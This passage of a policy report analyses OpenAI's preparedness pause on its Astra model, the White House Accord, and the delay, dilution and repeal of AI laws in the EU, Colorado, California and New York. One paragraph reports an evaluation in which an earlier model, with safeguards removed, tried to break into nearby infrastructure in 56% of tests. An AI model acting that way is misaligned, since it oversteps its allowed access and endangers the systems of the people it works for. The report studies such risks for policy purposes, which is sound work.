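| August 7 | Slowed work on Astra under the framework |
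| August 18 | Still held back its largest planned training run |
| August 28 | Restarted a large run under new security requirements |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The framework led OpenAI to slow work on Astra, train it under stricter conditions and delay its release. OpenAI decided the safeguards were good enough only 25 days after the first warning, although some experimental runs were still on hold.

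The delay did produce changes. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left nearby infrastructure open to attack, much as in the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into that infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. When Astra went on sale in September, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities and planned to extend access later to other defenders.

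OpenAI chose the tests and decided that the results were sufficient, so the framework never made the company depend on anyone else's judgement. It is also somewhat unclear who inside the company enforces the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times finding that, in the months before the Hugging Face incident, executives had pressed for faster model testing and the company had ignored staff concerns about security.

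Still, OpenAI followed an inconvenient rule for several weeks during a fierce race, which is more than the race model would predict. It had other reasons to comply, since it was about to raise money from the public and had just suffered an embarrassing failure. OpenAI stopped again on September 28, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The model was apparently GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company withheld.

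OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework to cover training as well as release and to suit more capable models. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December. On November 18 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it isolates models during research, monitors them inside the company and blocks misuse after release. A company can change a description of current practice more easily than a commitment, because it doesn't have to withdraw anything.

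For now, OpenAI's practice is stricter than its published rule. For example, the expensive monitoring it introduced in August goes beyond the April 2025 framework. Whether the new framework is stricter than the old one will depend on how much of its current practice OpenAI writes into it as requirements, and whether it keeps the competitor clause.

### The calls for a slower pace

Other companies' leaders had begun to say publicly that they wanted to slow down if everyone did. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support an international system to limit the speed of development. OpenAI helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The most prominent call for a slowdown came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic in September.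 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed it, according to Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that on September 13 Altman said "pacing" would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he supported independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping. A few days earlier he had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

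It is hard to know how much of this was caution. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power after Astra's launch that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company that can't serve its existing customers loses less by slowing down. Chen suspects another motive, that the largest companies were positioning themselves to write safety rules that they could afford to follow and smaller competitors could not. Both motives are compatible with real fear, and a pause would have the same effect on safety whatever the reason for it. But a company that paused because it lacked computing power would want to start again once the shortage ended.

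### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to put strong internal controls on their models, hire an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The controls should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking into other systems.

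The Accord's signatories didn't commit to slowing down. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name an overseer and a committee of about ten people, but he announced no means of enforcement. He had promised the same day never to stifle the technology. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to. Keeping a promise that requires little change is weak evidence that the companies would honor a harder one.

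The promise of an outside auditor could matter more, and it is also the part with the clearest sign of follow-through. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The groups work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This looks more substantial than the six days that METR and Redwood Research had to investigate the July incident. However, Altman had backed independent auditors before the Accord, so OpenAI might have done this anyway.

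The companies made less progress on controlling the pace of AI development. In October Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it hard to pace AI at all, let alone get every leading developer to agree on a method.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a common limit that no developer would cross until researchers had better ways to understand and monitor AI. He would base it partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th one a probability *p*ᵢ, then

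log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

with the sum running over all *N* tokens. Lower is better. At 0.70, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 50% on average (using the geometric mean). Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68. The advantage of such a measure is that it doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which dangerous ability will come next.

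A common limit is difficult to apply because companies cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's score. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 words, and the logarithms add up to −910 for both. If one company cuts the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,625, the first model scores 0.70 and the second scores 0.56, which appears to be far past the limit. Dividing by the number of words instead would give both 0.91, so the problem is easy to solve if the companies agree on the text and the method.

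On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI's own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that a company holding back alone could fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic had made almost the same argument in February to justify withdrawing a promise it had made alone. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

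## How AI laws are delayed, diluted and repealed

A law can bind every developer at once, so a careful company doesn't have to hold back alone. A law is also harder to undo than a company's own policy, because changing it usually takes a vote. Even so, governments weakened several of the first AI rules within about two years of adopting them. In Colorado and the European Union, they did so before the rules applied to anyone.

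### Repeal by signature

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told federal agencies to develop standards for AI. It also required developers to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump rescinded the order 448 days later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised the repeal in their party platform six months earlier. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirement in September 2024 but never finalized it.

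The testing institute that the Commerce Department set up under Biden still exists, under the name CAISI. A weaker form of the reporting came back after about 16 months, when Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026. The order offers developers a voluntary 30-day cybersecurity review before release, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) points out that, by its own terms, the order can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

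### Delay in Europe

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start in stages. The heaviest ones fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or works as a safety part in a medical device. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
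|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The European Commission proposed the amendments on November 19, 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. They entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

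The official reason for the delay, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The lack of standards is a fair reason, because a company can hardly show that it meets a standard nobody has written. But member states were supposed to set up the authorities, so their own lateness became a ground for postponing the law. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) gives a second reason, placing the amendments in an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness".

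Part of the delay's effect will be permanent. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The delay therefore exempts another 12 to 16 months' worth of products. The exemption may not last long for software that changes often, but a scanner or a lift controller can stay on sale for years.

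The amendments also softened some duties. For example, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding.

### Delay and replacement in Colorado

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. It was billed as the country's first comprehensive AI law, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law aimed to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a college place. Its duties were to start in February 2026, but legislators later moved the date to June 30, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

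The law's last weeks went quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 9 | xAI sues to block the law |
| April 24 | The US Justice Department asks to join xAI's side |
| April 27 | A federal magistrate judge suspends enforcement until the court rules on xAI's request |
| May 1 | Colorado senators introduce a replacement |
| May 14 | Polis signs it |

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in requesting the suspension, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). No court decided whether the law was valid, and it never took effect.

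The replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the broad duty to manage risks and focuses on notice, records and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. A company that uses a covered system to reject someone must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider. Until 2030, Weiser's office must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have since asked for more time.

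### Dilution before passage

California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
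|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Release banned | No ban | Release banned | No ban |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

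SB 1047 would also have required companies to undergo a yearly outside audit and to be able to shut a model down. Both states ended up with transparency laws, which let a company decide for itself whether a model is safe enough but require it to publish how it decides.

For a model whose training compute cost $500 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $50 million, 50 times the maximum under SB 53. However, SB 1047 reserved that fine for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 allows its smaller fine even if no harm has occurred.

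Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. OpenAI had warned that SB 1047 might drive engineers out of the state. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, and SB 53 drew on that report. Hochul presented New York's amended law as building on California's.

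This kind of dilution isn't strictly erosion, because a vetoed bill protects nobody, and SB 53 does more than SB 1047 did. But passing a law in both states required concessions, including giving up the power to stop a release.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried other means, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists:

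| Date | Federal move | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | An executive order sets up a task force to sue states and withholds some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws | No court ruling on a state law |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not enacted |
| July 1, 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes to declare that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |

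The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. States don't have to obey an executive order. Even so, the administration got some of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a case. Colorado's law was the only state law the December order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The administration's pressure was part of the reason for the attempt to replace it, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*.

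The pressure seems to have achieved little elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. Illinois's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in May.

Congress has also moved away from preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard.

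### Laws that companies can satisfy cheaply

A law can also remain in force but have little effect. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide most of its content.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It already had a voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but just before the law took effect on January 1, 2026, it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. Gallagher calls this framework significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk without tying binding protections to them. The legally binding document is therefore vaguer than the voluntary one. Anthropic explained that the voluntary policy would still describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

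Both accounts can be true. California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, so even a well-meaning company has a reason to promise the government less than it promises the public.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause 54 days after SB 53 took effect. The law did not apply to the promise, which was in Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than the framework the law covers. Even if the promise had been in the framework, SB 53 might not have prevented the withdrawal, because it lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons voluntarily.

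The $1 million maximum fine adds little pressure. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. If the company were found to have broken the law, alarmed customers and investors could cost it more than the fine, but a company that has written an undemanding framework is unlikely to break it.

Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, considers the law's lack of detail a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the standards, but would give the job to licensed private bodies under government supervision.

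### The argument from the race

Governments have given competition as a reason for most of these changes. The Commission cited Europe's competitiveness. Technology companies warned that Colorado's law would lead firms to avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. When the Justice Department (2026) joined the case, one of its officials said success in "the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation.

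In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri rejects all three assumptions it depends on: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

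Abiri disputes the first by citing figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He disputes the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. He disputes the third by arguing that unregulated development will spread tools for disinformation and then biological weapons, and may lead to systems that nobody can control. Each country deregulates because it fears the others, which makes all of them less safe.

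Abiri's first point is the strongest, and the short lag of open models behind closed ones supports it. But it also counts against regulation, because if rivals can match a capability within months, one country's law can't delay its arrival worldwide by much more than that. The second point is less convincing. A review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the rules improve it. Some AI safeguards, such as OpenAI's internal monitoring, are also clearly expensive.

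If Abiri is right about all three, a country would gain by regulating even if no other country did, so countries aren't in a true race that forces each of them to cheat. He says the idea of a race persists because it serves companies, which prefer freedom to accountability, and politicians, who prefer a simple story.

Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues instead that nations comply with international agreements only when compliance demands little of them. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, he says, but a data center that trains a dangerous model looks like one that forecasts the weather. An AI agreement would therefore restrain open societies, whose compliance others can see, while secretive governments ignored it. He adds that AI's benefits in medicine, farming and education would make restraint unpopular even at home.

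Koonin limits this argument to the development of more capable models. He says that rules on the use of AI in hiring, lending or medicine are feasible. Yet governments have so far used the race argument to weaken the laws that Colorado replaced and the EU postponed, which mostly regulate use. The argument is weakest against such laws, because a Denver bank that explains its loan refusals doesn't help China build a better model.

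Graylin and Rosenwasser dispute that China is racing without rules. Its public AI services must pass a security assessment before launch, and developers had registered more than 700 generative models by the end of 2025. These reviews also enforce political censorship, so they don't measure how seriously China takes catastrophic risk, but they show that a country can review models before release and still develop them quickly.

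Another objection is that heavy rules protect the largest companies. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% from one with $50 million. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that heavy-handed rules can entrench incumbents and point to Europe's shortage of leading AI developers, though they also blame a lack of venture capital there. Legislators can limit the problem by exempting small firms. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and the same $10 million would be less than 2% of their revenue.

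### Safety tools as an argument against law

Companies can also resist a law by pointing to their own technical safeguards. Yew and Judge describe two ways of doing this, based on a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu. A *mechanism of avoidance* puts an activity outside an existing law's reach. For example, encryption can leave a company with no readable messages to hand over to the authorities. A *mechanism of change* influences what the next law will require.

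Google used privacy technology in the second way while the EU was drafting the AI Act. It asked officials to prioritize tools that protect personal data, and noted that these tools would make it harder to prove compliance with the draft's rules on datasets or to give authorities direct access to the datasets. In 2023 OpenAI urged the US government to focus on developing methods of testing AI, which it called "nascent". Both requests had merit, since privacy tools do protect people and the tests were immature, but they also favored arrangements that left the companies with more control.

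SB 53 partly supports Yew and Judge's argument. According to Gallagher, legislators built the law around the companies' frameworks because they could not pass anything without working with the industry's approach. The frameworks probably helped to defeat stricter rules, but they also gave legislators something to write into law, and without them California might have had no frontier AI law.

### Lobbying, elections and second thoughts

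A law can be weakened for reasons other than company lobbying. If lobbying is responsible, the new text should resemble what companies asked for. If a new government is responsible, the change should come soon after an election. If the revision was made in good faith, the law's original supporters should back it and be able to name the fault it fixes.

| Measure | Adopted | Weakened | Interval | Likely causes |
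|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 months | Change of government |
| Colorado's AI law | May 2024 | May 2026 | 24 months | Industry and federal pressure, and honest revision |
| EU high-risk duties | August 2024 | July 2026 | 24 months | Late preparation and worry about competitiveness |
| RAISE Act | June 2025 | December 2025 | 6 months | The governor's terms and industry opposition |

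Colorado is the hardest case to classify. According to the National Law Review, Polis asked for revisions when he signed the original law, long before Trump's order. The law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, also sponsored its replacement and told CBS News (2026) that the first version was "pretty aggressive". The replacement passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, so its support went well beyond the original law's opponents. But legislators had had two years to revise the law, and they introduced and passed the replacement in 11 days, right after the federal government went to court. Colorado's politicians probably did want to revise the law, and outside pressure probably determined when they did it and how much they removed.

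In New York, the industry's opposition was unusually open. In November 2025, a political fund with more than $100 million, whose backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. Hochul settled the amendments a month later. The amended bill was much closer to California's law, which companies preferred, but governors also have reasons other than industry pressure to want one standard across large states.

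### How long laws usually last

John Coffee (2012), a professor of securities law, describes a "regulatory sine curve" in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*. After a financial crash, public anger lets legislators pass strict rules over the industry's objections. Once markets recover, voters lose interest, but banks stay involved because each has a lot of money at stake. Banks are also well organized, so regulation weakens until the next crash.

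The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis, fits this pattern. It put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. Less than eight years later, in May 2018, Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold.

Coffee's curve starts with a disaster, but legislators passed the first AI laws without one. Those laws therefore had less public anger behind them than Dodd-Frank did, which may help explain why they weakened in two years instead of eight. Long waits before they took effect probably contributed too, because companies can estimate what a law will cost them before it starts, while the people it would protect don't yet know they will need it. Nobody in Colorado had received an explanation or won an appeal under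 the 2024 law, so it had no existing beneficiaries.

Political scientists disagree about how long government organizations last. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 US federal organizations from 1923, or 85%, still existed in 1973. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended. Much of the difference arises because Kaufman started with organizations that already existed in 1923, some of them very old, while Lewis included young agencies, many of which don't last. Lewis's figure is more relevant to AI rules, which are all young, although it covers agencies rather than laws.

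Lewis also found that agencies are in more danger after political power changes hands. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found a similar pattern among federal domestic programs established between 1971 and 2003. Programs were more likely to end or shrink as the party balance in Congress moved further from what it was when they were created.

Biden's order was revoked after the presidency changed parties. In Colorado, however, the same governor and sponsor replaced their own law while their party remained in control. A study of existing programs would also miss the Colorado law because it never took effect. Research on durability may therefore understate the risk to rules that take effect long after they pass.

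### Rules that took effect

Other AI rules took effect on time. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Digital Omnibus did not change the duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose models like the ones behind chatbots. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as people losing control of a model or using it to help make biological weapons. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's.

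The Omnibus even added a prohibition. Since December 2, 2026, nobody in the EU may sell or use AI systems for making realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. The Omnibus gave these systems about four months, while hiring software got another 16. Victims were easy to identify, and few respectable companies would lose money from the ban.

The ban also covers general systems that can foreseeably produce such images, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples include cleaned training data, refusal training and filters. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and work against foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". As safeguards improve, the legal minimum will rise without another vote. Stripping out refusals by fine-tuning may well count as significant modification,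 which would give developers of open models some relief. They must still take reasonable corrective measures when they learn of misuse.

The most forceful action against a released AI model used export control powers that predate chatbots. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. By July 1, the department had reversed its decision on Fable 5.

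The order shows that a government can stop a commercial model overnight, whatever the company stands to lose. But it lasted less than three weeks, and an official could lift it as easily as impose it. Graylin and Rosenwasser think it made foreign customers distrust American AI. They note that Z.ai, a Chinese company, released its open GLM-5.2 the next day, though it must have been preparing the model long before.

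Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, a stricter rule than the one Newsom vetoed. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, giving opponents about as long to weaken them as opponents of Colorado's law had before its first deadline, which was postponed.
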